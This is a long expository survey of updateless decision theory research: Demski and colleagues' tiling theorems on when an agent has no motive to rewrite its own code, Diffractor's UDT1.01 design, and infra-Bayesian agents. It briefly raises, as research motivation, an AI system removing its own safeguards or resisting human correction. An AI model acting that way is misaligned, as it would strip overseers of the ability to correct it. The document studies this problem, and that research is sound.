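Game theorists usually explain stable patterns of behaviour as the result of players learning from earlier rounds, real or imagined. An agent that picks its policy before looking at any evidence can't do this. Demski suggests that even FairBot relies on something like learning. In the sequence of worlds used to calculate its choice, FairBot cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated in every lower world, like a player in a repeated game who never forgives a defection.

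Two copies of one agent avoid the problem because they start from the same beliefs. Separate agents have no reason to start from the same beliefs, so each may prepare for possibilities that the other has never considered. Demski still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about ordinary observations such as coin tosses, but no longer thought it made sense to be updateless about the results of calculations. One proposal in the post is to let agents learn from experience when to act as an updateless agent would. Demski was unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

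## Updateless agents that can change their own code

Supporters of updateless decision theory argue that an agent using it would have no reason to rewrite itself, whereas a CDT agent that expected to meet a predictor would. The argument remained informal for more than fifteen years. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published *Understanding Trust*, which contains what they believe are the first theorems on the question. They describe the results as mathematical sketches.

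A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat like the tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later moment when given the chance. They study tiling because of AI safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system would remove it at the first opportunity. The same definition of trust applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system deciding whether to let people correct it.

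Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves the action safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument for building it is that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will have proved them safe. This argument requires PA to prove "if PA proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", but by Löb's theorem PA proves such a statement only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

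Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, Demski said he had lost interest in the logical approach because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and needed solutions that looked less suspicious.

### Rewiring and pretending to rewire

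*Understanding Trust* treats a policy as a table and counts whatever the agent remembers as part of its observation. Some actions are self-modifying, and each of these overwrites a specified list of table entries. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the table. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to solder so convincingly that no observer could tell.

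A policy's effective policy is the result of replacing each self-modifying action with its twin and writing the changes that action would have made into the table. Suppose a robot's policy is to solder in the morning and press a red button in the evening, but the soldering forces it to press the green button instead. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder in the morning and press green in the evening. The robot's outward behavior is the same under both policies.

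Modifications in this model always work, and what they do cannot depend on the current policy. The model also excludes modifications that would overwrite each other forever, because every policy must have exactly one effective policy. A real agent would edit its source code and have to work out which of its future actions the edit would change.

### The theorem for UDT1.1

The first theorem states that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. It needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for staying as they are. The proof is short:

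1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy includes none, and leads to the same outward behaviour.
3. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility.
4. UDT1.1 therefore has an equally good policy that leaves its code alone.

The robot that solders does no better than the robot that pretends to solder and then presses green by choice.

Policy Fairness excludes some plausible situations. In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose the driver cannot follow an argument about decision theory but can open the robot up and recognise a wire that forces it to pay. If she rescues only robots that have the wire, a UDT1.1 robot would install it, even though it would have paid without it. The assumption also ignores the time a program spends computing, so the theorem does not cover changes made for speed, such as replacing a long calculation with a stored answer.

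In *coherent care* (2026), Demski builds a similar restriction into the definition of a decision problem. The environment may query what the agent would do in any number of situations, but it may not read the agent's code.

The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent between soldering and pretending. The agent might then do either, and a tiny reward for soldering would make it solder.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for a different reason. A single calculation fixes every action, so the agent never has to trust its later decisions. Even if it repeats the calculation each time it acts, it does no significant reasoning about its other selves. UDT1, which chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about the rest, comes closer to what they want.

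### UDT1 and its coordination problem

UDT1 can have a good reason to rewrite its own code. In the game with the red and green buttons, suppose the first turn offers a third option, which presses green and also changes the agent's code so that it presses green on the second turn. An agent that is 90% sure it will press red on the second turn values pressing red now at only $4.50 and the third option at $10. It therefore takes the third option and becomes more like UDT1.1.

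The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button-presser above violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, yet green looks worse than red when the agent considers the first turn alone.

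If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred soldering at some observation, so that its policy included soldering there. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy, which has the robot pretend instead, would be equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, pretending would then have to look at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the strict preference.

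Demski and colleagues are not happy with this proof either. The agent trusts itself only because the proof assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proof does not depend on how the agent reaches those decisions.

### Trusting a self one cannot predict

They wanted a result that respects the Vingean principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013. Under this principle, a theorem about trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do. The agent must base its trust on more general facts about its later self, such as the rule that self will use to decide. A chess player can similarly trust a stronger player's next move without being able to predict it.

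The third theorem considers two observations, which can be thought of as now and later. It replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action now forces one ordinary action at one other observation, and changes nothing else.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: rewiring oneself to do b later is worth the same as pretending to rewire, given that one will do b later anyway.
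- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent values "the later half of the best pair of actions, whatever that turns out to be" at least as highly as it values the best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the later half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow the UDT1 rule, though it may not know which action the rule will select.

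In the proof, m is a self-modifying action that forces b, m′ is its ordinary counterpart, x is any ordinary action now, and y is any action later. Y means "the later half of the best pair" and Z means "whatever UDT1 selects later". The agent may not be able to tell which particular action either description refers to.

```
          E(u | now = m)
  =       E(u | now = m′, later = b)    Fine-Grained Fairness
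  ≤ max   E(u | now = x,  later = b)    m′ is one choice of x
  ≤ max   E(u | now = x,  later = y)    b is one choice of y
  ≤ max   E(u | now = x,  later = Y)    Faith in Joint Argmax
  =  max  E(u | now = x,  later = Z)    Action Coordination
  =  max  E(u | now = x)                Knowledge of Decision Procedure
```

Each maximum is over x, and also over y in the line where y appears. The last line is the value of the best ordinary action now, so rewiring is worth no more than that action.

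In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent learns of the game before the coin toss and can change its code so that it will pay on tails. A CDT agent would make the change, because it expects to refuse otherwise and the change is worth $45 in expectation. A UDT1 agent that meets the assumptions already expects $45 without the change.

The paper's appendix gives an earlier version of the theorem with a stricter assumption about coordination, which is that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. The game with the buttons always violates this assumption, because red is best if the agent presses red on the other turn, and green is best if it presses green. The version in the main text assumes only that the agent's separate choices lead to the best pair of actions, so it can cover the game if the agent's prior favours green.

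### How much the agent has to know about itself

To rely on Joint Argmax, an agent must be certain how its own later calculation will come out. Suppose the UDT1 agent in counterfactual mugging values paying at $45 but is only 90% sure that its later calculation will favour paying. Relying on its later self is then worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50. The wire is worth $45, so the agent would give up to $4.50 for it, even if its later self would in fact have paid.

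To avoid this, the agent must already value its later choice as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it must estimate the action's value as accurately as if it could.

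The theorem also puts expectations inside expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues worked out in 2013 how a probability distribution can describe itself without contradiction, but their system is not computationally feasible.

Demski and colleagues think the severe limits on self-modification could be relaxed considerably, but they expect some to remain for agents that learn. An agent that permanently changes how it behaves in infinitely many situations will never have seen all the consequences, so it cannot learn whether such changes are good.

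### What a program observes while it is thinking

The theorems for UDT1 assume a prior that covers facts about the agent's own calculations. Logical induction provides computable probabilities for such facts, and Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for agents based on it, according to *Seeking Collaborators*. Logical induction does not provide everything UDT needs, but in 2023 Martín Soto and Demski worked out extra conditions that let them specify a version of UDT for a logical inductor, in *Logically updateless decision-making*. Demski and colleagues say this version is not very good, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

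One difficulty, which also affects policy selection, is that the inductor's early probabilities are unreliable. An updateless agent with an ordinary prior often avoids this kind of trouble because it behaves as though it had updated. For any choice φ and any complete list of mutually exclusive observations o, its expected utility splits into branches:

```
E(u | φ) = Σ_o  p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)
```

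If φ is an action in one branch and barely affects the other branches or the probability of any branch, the agent can choose it by considering that branch alone, as an updating agent would. Demski and colleagues want UDT to treat the results of its calculations this way whenever doing so benefits it, as counterfactual mugging with evidence illustrates, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

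The formula requires a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what those are for a program that is still thinking. With ordinary uncertainty, the observations are what the agent sees, but a program that thinks for another hour may change many of its probabilities without seeing anything new. It also cannot summarise what it has learned as a list of known facts, because some of it consists of guesses drawn from those facts. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so a policy becomes a function from complete belief states to actions.

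This makes the observations too large for the inductor to price. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for a finite number of sentences. A sentence describing all those prices would have to mention every priced sentence, so it would be longer than any of them and have no price itself. The inductor therefore assigns no probability to reaching a given belief state, but UDT needs those probabilities to weight its branches.

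### Bayesian logical induction

Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around the size problem in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. He starts with an inductor Q whose prices on each day already obey the basic laws of probability. Sentences with real market prices count as small, and all others count as large. Because no trader deals in the large sentences while they are large, a designer can assign them any prices without making the market exploitable. Eisenstat uses this freedom to build a second inductor, P, by four rules:

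1. P gives each small sentence the same price as Q, after rounding.
2. Given that Q will have a certain price list on a later day, P adopts the prices on that list.
3. Given the price lists for several later days, P adopts the latest one.
4. P's price for a sentence today equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how probable P considers each price list.

The rounding keeps the number of possible price lists finite, and it must become finer quickly enough to keep the market unexploitable. Demski and colleagues also suggest a version without rounding, based on how close tomorrow's prices will be to each possible list.

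With these rules, each day's beliefs become the next day's through an ordinary Bayesian update on the sentence "today's price list is such-and-such". That sentence serves as the observation UDT was missing.

In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the inductor prices "Omega's digit is even" at 50 cents today and will finish calculating the digit tomorrow. There are two possible price lists, one with the sentence at $1 and one with it at $0, and the fourth rule gives each a probability of ½. A policy can specify "pay if my price list has the sentence at $1". This policy would be worth $45 if the inductor also had sensible expectations about what follows from each policy.

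But the four rules also permit a useless answer. P can be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which satisfies the fourth rule trivially. In the example, P would then give probability 1 to a list on which the sentence still costs 50 cents. It would give probability zero to the two lists that could occur, so the agent's plans for them would not affect its expected payoff. Any change in prices would also require an update on something P considered impossible. P's beliefs about small sentences would probably allow for price changes, which would conflict with this certainty. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete and needs further constraints on large sentences.

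### What remains a conjecture

UDT1 also has to estimate how well things will go if it takes a given action in a given belief state. A sentence such as "if my price list is Q, I pay" is large because it contains the whole list. UDT1 therefore needs a rule for how the agent's beliefs about small sentences should shape its expectations given large ones.

Soto proposed a rule called universal instantiation, under which the agent should believe each particular case of a general statement at least as strongly as the general statement itself, even if the case takes a long sentence to write out. For example, if the agent believes that Omega correctly predicts its answer whatever its price list is, it should also believe this for each price list written out in full. Another proposed rule is that the agent's expected total from two sources should equal the sum of what it expects from each.

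Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these rules would let UDT1 work with a logical inductor and lead to more realistic tiling theorems. They haven't proved this, and they expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

### When every action might disrupt the agent

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changes a different part of the model. *Understanding Trust* separates self-modifying actions from ordinary ones and assumes that the effects of self-modification are known and certain. In the later paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and the agent estimates that chance from its own beliefs.

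This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which can damage its processor by walking into a wall as well as by soldering. Suppose an action earns $1 but has a 5% chance of spoiling a later choice worth $10. The expected loss is 50 cents, so the action is still worth taking. At a 15% chance, the expected loss would be $1.50, and the agent should not take the action. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

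### Replacing perfect self-knowledge with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* returns to the assumption about chess moves. It appeared on the research site of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics, some time after *Communication & Trust*. Its first theorem shows that small failures of the assumption do limited harm. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, its preference for rewiring itself is also at most ε. The gap enters the chain of inequalities at only one step, and the other steps do not enlarge it. In the example with the wire, ε is $4.50.

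The paper then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's method of testing hypotheses that promise rewards. An agent that had always paid Omega would learn what its later choices are worth, and the $4.50 gap would shrink. By the theorem, the average gap over all rounds so far approaches zero. Individual rounds can still go wrong if such failures become rare enough. For example, a loss of $1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 averages 0.4 cents over the first thousand rounds.

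The agent can also be wrong about whether its separate choices lead to the best pair, so the paper needs a further condition. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if followed by a good later action and 0.2 if followed by a bad one, while action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does later. But if the agent expects to take the bad later action if it chooses A and the good one if it chooses B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and chooses B. One solution is to assume that the agent's action now gives no information about its later action, and that some action now is best whatever happens later. A weaker condition requires only that the action the agent takes now is best whatever it does later. The button game fails both conditions, because the best button on one turn depends on the choice made on the other.

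Exploration makes these conditions unnecessary. The agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because under Fine-Grained Fairness it can learn how good the modification is by pretending to make it and voluntarily taking the action it would have forced. The agent's average preference for rewiring itself still approaches zero, and in the long run its average reward approaches that of the best combination.

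This does not help an agent that faces a decision only once. The proof also assumes that each combination of actions always has the same average reward, which excludes Garrabrant's problem, where a bonus depends on how likely the agent is to take the $5. The agent now chooses its two actions as a pair, which makes it more like UDT1.1 and weakens the sense in which it trusts one decision when making another. The theorems assume a Bayesian logical inductor that follows the extra rules Demski and colleagues had conjectured would be enough, but do not show how to build one.

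All these results still limit each modification to a single action at one other observation. A successor that ran a separate inductor would have its own prices, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* leaves open how the original agent should value the successor's choices.

In *coherent care*, Demski describes having many ideas for the next tiling theorem but struggling to narrow them down to an achievable step. According to *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective research fellows, Demski has set aside the attempt to combine UDT with learning in favour of a model in which the agents do update. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. The problem is to find out when the first should trust the second.

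## UDT1.01, a design for limited computing power

The tiling theorems concern agents that already have a prior and know, or eventually learn, what their choices are worth. They don't show how an agent with limited computing power could find a good policy when there are too many to list. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor 2024) addresses that problem. Diffractor is the forum name of Alexander Appel, who had been helping Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm. UDT1.01 is between Dai's two versions. It chooses one action at a time, as UDT1 does, but bases each choice on an estimate of the agent's whole policy.

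### A class of worlds too large to learn

Diffractor explains the slow progress on UDT with an idea from learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can learn from data. Suppose a learner has to learn which 20-bit strings have some property. If the property could be anything, the learner can't infer the answer for one string from the answers for others, so it needs the answers for all 1,048,576 strings. If it knows that the property is "the kth bit is 1" for some k, the answers for five well-chosen strings are enough.

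UDT1.1 faces the first kind of problem, because its environment may react to the whole policy in any way. No algorithm can learn to do well in all such environments. For the ten-step problem, describing an arbitrary environment takes roughly 10^311 numbers.

Diffractor objects that researchers put all this data into the prior without explaining where it came from. One could reply that an agent is just updating when it finds out which environment it is in. Diffractor thinks this reply is tempting only because nobody has said exactly what the prior contains. Diffractor also predicts that any prior that leads to provably good behaviour will favour a much smaller set of environments that an agent could learn.

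Earlier results fit this diagnosis because they rely on either a game tree small enough to write out or an environment that changes smoothly with the policy.

### Effects that add up

Diffractor's main restriction is called local affineness. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1, and let π(k) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 at history k. An environment is locally affine if, for every history h, the probability that the next observation is 1 has this form:

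```
P(next observation at h is 1) = c_h + Σ_k  m_h(k) · π(k)
```

Here c_h is a constant, and m_h(k) measures how much the choice at k matters at h. The effect of changing one choice doesn't depend on the others, so the effects of separate changes add up. Counterfactual mugging has this property. If the agent pays on tails with probability x, Omega pays on heads with probability x, so raising x by 0.1 always raises the chance that Omega pays on heads by 0.1.

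The rule fails for some other predictors. Suppose a predictor gives a prize only if two separate simulations of the agent, one for each turn at the buttons, both press green. If the agent presses green with probability x on the first turn and y on the second, the chance of the prize is xy. When x and y are both 0.5, the chance is 0.25. Raising either one by 0.1 adds 0.05, but raising both gives 0.36, which is more than the 0.35 obtained by adding the two separate gains.

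An agent with a rough idea of its current policy can therefore use a locally affine approximation to almost any environment whose probabilities change smoothly with the policy. But the approximation can fail badly for large changes in policy. Around the policy of always pressing green, the approximation is x + y − 1, which gives a "probability" of −1 for an agent that never presses green. Diffractor calls an environment strongly locally affine if the formula gives a valid probability for every policy.

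For the ten-step problem, the restriction reduces the description from roughly 10^311 numbers to about four million, because the agent needs entries only for the effect of each choice on each history, not for every policy.

### How much a choice can matter elsewhere

The number m_h(k) is the influence of the choice at k on what happens at h. An influence of 0.03 means switching from action 0 to action 1 at k raises the probability of observation 1 at h by three percentage points. A negative influence means the switch lowers that probability. The influence measure uses only the absolute value of each influence.

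In counterfactual mugging, the influence of the agent's answer when the coin lands tails is how much that answer changes the chance that Omega pays on heads. Dai's subroutine M had to estimate the same quantity, so an agent that uses influence measures still needs a way to find their values.

Diffractor introduced influence measures partly to find out whether an updateless agent would be stuck forever with foolish plans it made early on. Suppose the agent has seen ten fair coin tosses, so the probability of its history was 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If it believes that its present choice changes the chance of the first toss landing heads by 3%, that influence is much larger than the probability of its history, so the effect on the first toss will tend to decide what it does, even if the belief is wrong. If it believed the influence was only 0.001%, the ordinary consequences of its choice would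 usually decide.

In a strongly locally affine environment, the influences on any one history add up to at most 1. Suppose the agent makes every choice in the way that raises a certain probability, and then makes every choice in the way that lowers it. The two results differ by the sum of the influences, and no probability can change by more than 1. A thousand choices therefore can't each have an influence of 0.03, because together they would change the probability by 30.

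This also limits how often the agent gives in to its early self. By Diffractor's rough test, the agent gives in only at histories whose influence on the start is larger than their probability. The expected number of times this happens over the agent's whole life is the sum of those probabilities, which is at most 1.

Some traps fall outside this limit. Suppose the agent gets a prize only if a predictor expects it to obey at a thousand different histories. Around the policy of always obeying, each choice has an influence of 1, for a total of 1,000. The environment isn't strongly locally affine, but an agent that approximated it around that policy would think it had to obey everywhere, whatever it had since learned.

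The limit also holds only on average, so the agent's early self could still decide every choice on histories that the agent considers very improbable. Diffractor would prefer a guarantee that the share of choices decided by the early self falls towards zero along every history.

### Small improvements instead of a complete search

Local affineness doesn't make the best policy easy to find, because expected utility can still depend on several choices at once. Diffractor illustrates this with the Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the agent's probability of fighting:

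```
U(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²
```

Expected utility is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 9/16. The chance of a fight and the chance that the monster is prepared each change in proportion to p, but expected utility depends on their product.

The agent estimates its current policy and works out which action it should take slightly more often, rather than searching for the best policy. In the Surprise Game, the slope is 0.5 − 2p, so a little more fighting helps if p is below ¼. The agent could repeatedly adjust its estimate in the better direction, which would be ordinary gradient ascent. Diffractor suggests a cruder method, in which the agent calculates the slope once and fights if a little more fighting would help.

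If the agent estimates p from its own record, starting at zero, it fights in rounds 1, 6, 10 and 14, and in every fourth round after that. It therefore fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. Diffractor expects the same from an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. If the market price implied that the agent would nearly always fight, the agent would take the safe option and traders could profit from the error, so the price should stay close to ¼.

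The average payoff is 9/16 only if the monster can't tell which rounds are coming. A monster that could follow the agent's calculation would be ready every time, and the agent would average only 0.375, less than it would get by always playing safe.

The method can also get stuck at a local optimum. In the game with the red and green buttons, an agent that expects to press red twice will do so, as UDT1 does. Diffractor set this coordination problem aside, hoping that gradient methods will usually find good policies when they have very many choices to adjust. Gradient methods often found good policies on Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark.

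### Observations that nobody planned for

So far the influences have been facts that the agent somehow knows. A real agent would have to calculate or learn them, and Diffractor counts the results as observations too, since they affect what the agent does.

An observation is plannable if the agent can write a policy entry for it in advance, such as "if the coin lands tails, pay". An unplanned observation is one the agent can't or didn't prepare for, such as its estimate of how useful a sandwich would be, its forecast of tomorrow's weather or its guess about its own policy. The agent sees many such estimates while working out its policy, so it can't have decided in advance how to respond to all of them.

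Adding the possible results of calculations to the policy doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-step problem, the agent receives one of two observations at each step, which gives 1,024 complete histories. If it also planned for 100 possible results of a calculation at each step, it would have 200 possibilities per step and about 10^23 histories. Planning for those would require more calculations, and the policy wouldn't cover their results either.

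Diffractor therefore gives up on complete updatelessness and concludes that an agent has to learn to act as if it weren't learning. At a minimum, though, the agent's ability to think should never leave it worse off than if it had committed in advance to an action that depends only on plannable observations.

UDT1.01 is meant to achieve this. Diffractor first tried to write the rule directly, then derived a better version by asking which way of responding to unplanned observations an agent should use slightly more often. Under certain assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 helps at least as much as adding a little of any other method, whatever mixture of methods the agent already uses at a given plannable history.

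### The four terms

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes four kinds of consideration that go into the agent's choice. In outline, the agent takes the action with the highest total:

```
total for an action =
    its effects on the future
  + its effects on the past, through predictors
  + its effects on other branches
  + a correction for mistakes that earlier selves expected
```

The agent's estimates of these effects may change over time, so the rule has to specify which beliefs to use. For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs of the past self that thought the choice would affect it. For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in.

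In each case, this is the best-informed self that could still have made a commitment before seeing the result. A later self would treat the matter as settled, and an earlier one would have preferred to wait for more information. The agent can't rely on its counterpart in another branch, because that counterpart's commitments can't bind it. There may also be no fact about what the counterpart would believe if, for example, the digits of π were different.

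The table shows the rule applied to the decision to pay in two of the test problems. In counterfactual mugging, the coin has landed tails. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent has reached the city but had expected to refuse to pay, so it had only a 1% chance of getting there. The rule weights each effect by its probability under the earlier beliefs.

| Effect of paying | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker |
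|---|---|---|
| On the future | ½ × (−$10) = −$5 | 0.01 × (−$1,000) = −$10 |
| On the past | $0 | 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 |
| On other branches | ½ × $100 = $50 | $0 |
| Correction | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $45 | $979,990 |

The agent pays in both cases. A hitchhiker who had expected to pay would get slightly different figures, −$990 and $979,020, and would still pay. In XOR blackmail, paying doesn't affect the termites and makes the letter more likely to arrive, so the agent refuses.

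The correction is zero here because the earlier self has no reason to expect a mistake. It matters when committing early has an effect that the later self would overlook. For example, an opponent might see a commitment the agent makes now but be unable to predict the agent's later decisions. If the earlier self values a commitment at $10 and expects its later self to value the same action at only $6, the correction is meant to account for that $4 error. Diffractor's first version of the rule lacked this term, which turned up unexpectedly in the derivation.

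The agent can drop an earlier commitment if it later finds that more is at stake. Suppose that, after the coin lands tails, the agent discovers that it needs the $10 for something worth $1,000 to it. Paying then has a total of −$500 + $50 = −$450, so the agent refuses. The earlier self didn't have to foresee this exception. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, a promise made with one life at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake, though the agent will keep the promise if it can find a way to do so without sacrificing too much.

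The earlier selves also don't have to know exactly how each choice helps. A person may believe that keeping secrets is generally useful without being able to list the occasions when it will help. If each self estimates only how future choices affect its present expected utility and the probabilities it is concerned with, the ten-step problem needs roughly two thousand numbers instead of four million. Part of this simplification comes from an update rule in Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, which summarises everything outside the agent's present situation in a similar way. Grouping similar situations could reduce the count much further, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to choose the groups.

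### Beliefs that can answer new questions

In Nesov's original story, the agent first hears about Omega after the coin has landed. Under the rule, it must use the beliefs it had before the toss, when it had never thought about Omega. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes treating those beliefs as a program that can answer new questions, since a list of answers would not include any about Omega. The agent can then work out later what its earlier self would have thought.

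This could defeat the purpose if the program had unlimited time to think. Omega might ask for $10 because the trillionth digit of π is even. If the agent worked out the digit while reconstructing its earlier beliefs, it would refuse. Diffractor therefore limits the program's thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. At one second per zero, it would get 12 seconds for the trillionth digit and 15 for the quadrillionth. That is enough to understand the question but not to calculate the digit, so the agent pays.

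It keeps its money if Omega uses the third digit of π, which is obviously a 4. It also refuses to pay if Omega spends months specifying the billionth digit as "one plus one plus one" and so on, because the agent can calculate the digit in the meantime. One commenter thought that what matters is whether the agent trusts Omega not to have looked up the digit before making the offer, not how hard the digit is to calculate.

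An ordinary logical inductor prices too few sentences to answer questions in this way, because the number of questions about what the agent might do grows exponentially with the length of its histories. Each price can also depend on every other price, so the inductor has to compute them all together. And if a trader could bet on any of infinitely many sentences, the inductor would have to check all the trader's bets to make sure the trader hadn't overspent.

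Diffractor's solution is to group the infinitely many sentences by length. Each day the traders start with their money at the shortest sentences and work up to longer ones. When they bet on a sentence, they may look only at prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. To price a five-symbol sentence on day 3, the inductor therefore has to consider only five lengths on three days, which gives 15 finite problems.

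The hotel also solves the budgeting problem. On each floor, a trader can spend only what it brought up from below and what it left there the day before. If it arrives with $10, spends $4 and leaves $2 behind, it takes $4 to the next floor. The inductor can check each floor separately. It pays any winnings on the ground floor the next day. The post generalises this to any arrangement in which each group of sentences is finite and depends on finitely many other groups.

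This gives an early inductor prices for arbitrarily long sentences, but three problems remain:

- The traders can't use prices on higher floors to correct prices on lower ones. An agent's estimate of its utility should equal the average of what it expects to estimate later, but the usual way to enforce this is to bet on the short sentence after looking at the longer ones. Diffractor had relied on an argument of this kind to show that an agent would want to adopt a rule like UDT1.01.
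- A trader can move some prices a long way with very little money. It could therefore make thousands of choices seem to have a large influence on the past, and the agent would be stuck with bad early plans. An auction might prevent this by making traders put up real money for each claim of influence, but Diffractor hasn't worked out how to run one.
- Prices for very long sentences may be worthless. A trader that always carries its money upwards never gets it back, while one that leaves some on each floor eventually has almost nothing to spend. Diffractor is confident that, for any constant c, the prices on day n will eventually be good for sentences of up to cn symbols. For much longer sentences, traders can enforce sensible prices only on increasingly rare days.

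The third problem makes limits on the influence of later choices more important. An early self may have worthless beliefs about the distant future, but if it expects choices made then to have almost no effect on it, the later self can ignore those beliefs.

### Five posts out of ten

The sequence began on 31 March 2024, and Diffractor published the third post on 12 April. According to the index, the eighth of ten planned posts will give an algorithm. Only five posts were listed in December 2025, and the rest do not appear to have come out.

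The five posts define locally affine environments and influence measures, describe the four terms, and specify whose beliefs each term should use. Diffractor postpones discussing the rule's assumptions but admits they are worryingly strong. The posts also contain no routine for estimating influences in an unfamiliar world. Diffractor tried to use a logical inductor for this and could not make it work, even with the hotel arrangement.

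A programmer can still apply the rule to a small problem by supplying the influences, as in the table above. For larger problems, UDT1.01 cannot yet be run as an agent. In the fifth post, Diffractor encourages others to continue the work on logical inductors and says they will probably get further.

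## Infra-Bayesian agents that learn

Before UDT1.01, Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that combines updateless choice with learning. Most of its ideas came from Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI. They presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes" that had led researchers to invent UDT, or at least a very large class of them. Kosoy added that nobody had fully formalised UDT before.

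### Hypotheses that leave things out

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An agent smaller than its world can't store an exactly correct hypothesis of this kind, and Bayesian updating offers few guarantees when none of the agent's hypotheses is correct.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that share some property. For a sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that make this certain. These distributions can differ in any way on the other bits, which may follow no computable rule. If the agent averaged over the set, it would again have a definite forecast for every bit.

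Instead, the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It judges a policy by the lowest expected utility that the policy has under any member, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best. If the agent has several hypotheses, it gives each a prior weight w(h) and averages the worst cases:

```
value of a policy = Σ_h  w(h) · (its lowest expected utility under any member of h)
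```

If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary expected utility that UDT1.1 maximises.

### What the agent remembers about other branches

The obvious way to update a set is to update each of its members by Bayes' rule, but this can make the agent abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which:

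- In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The other two policies also have worst cases below 0.5, so the best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent considers only this branch, both choices have a worst case of 0, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

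The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping two numbers for each member of the set. One, λ, is the probability that the member gave to the observed branch. The other, b, is the expected utility that the agent's policy earns in all the other branches. The agent then judges an action by the lowest value of:

```
λ · (expected utility in this branch) + b
```

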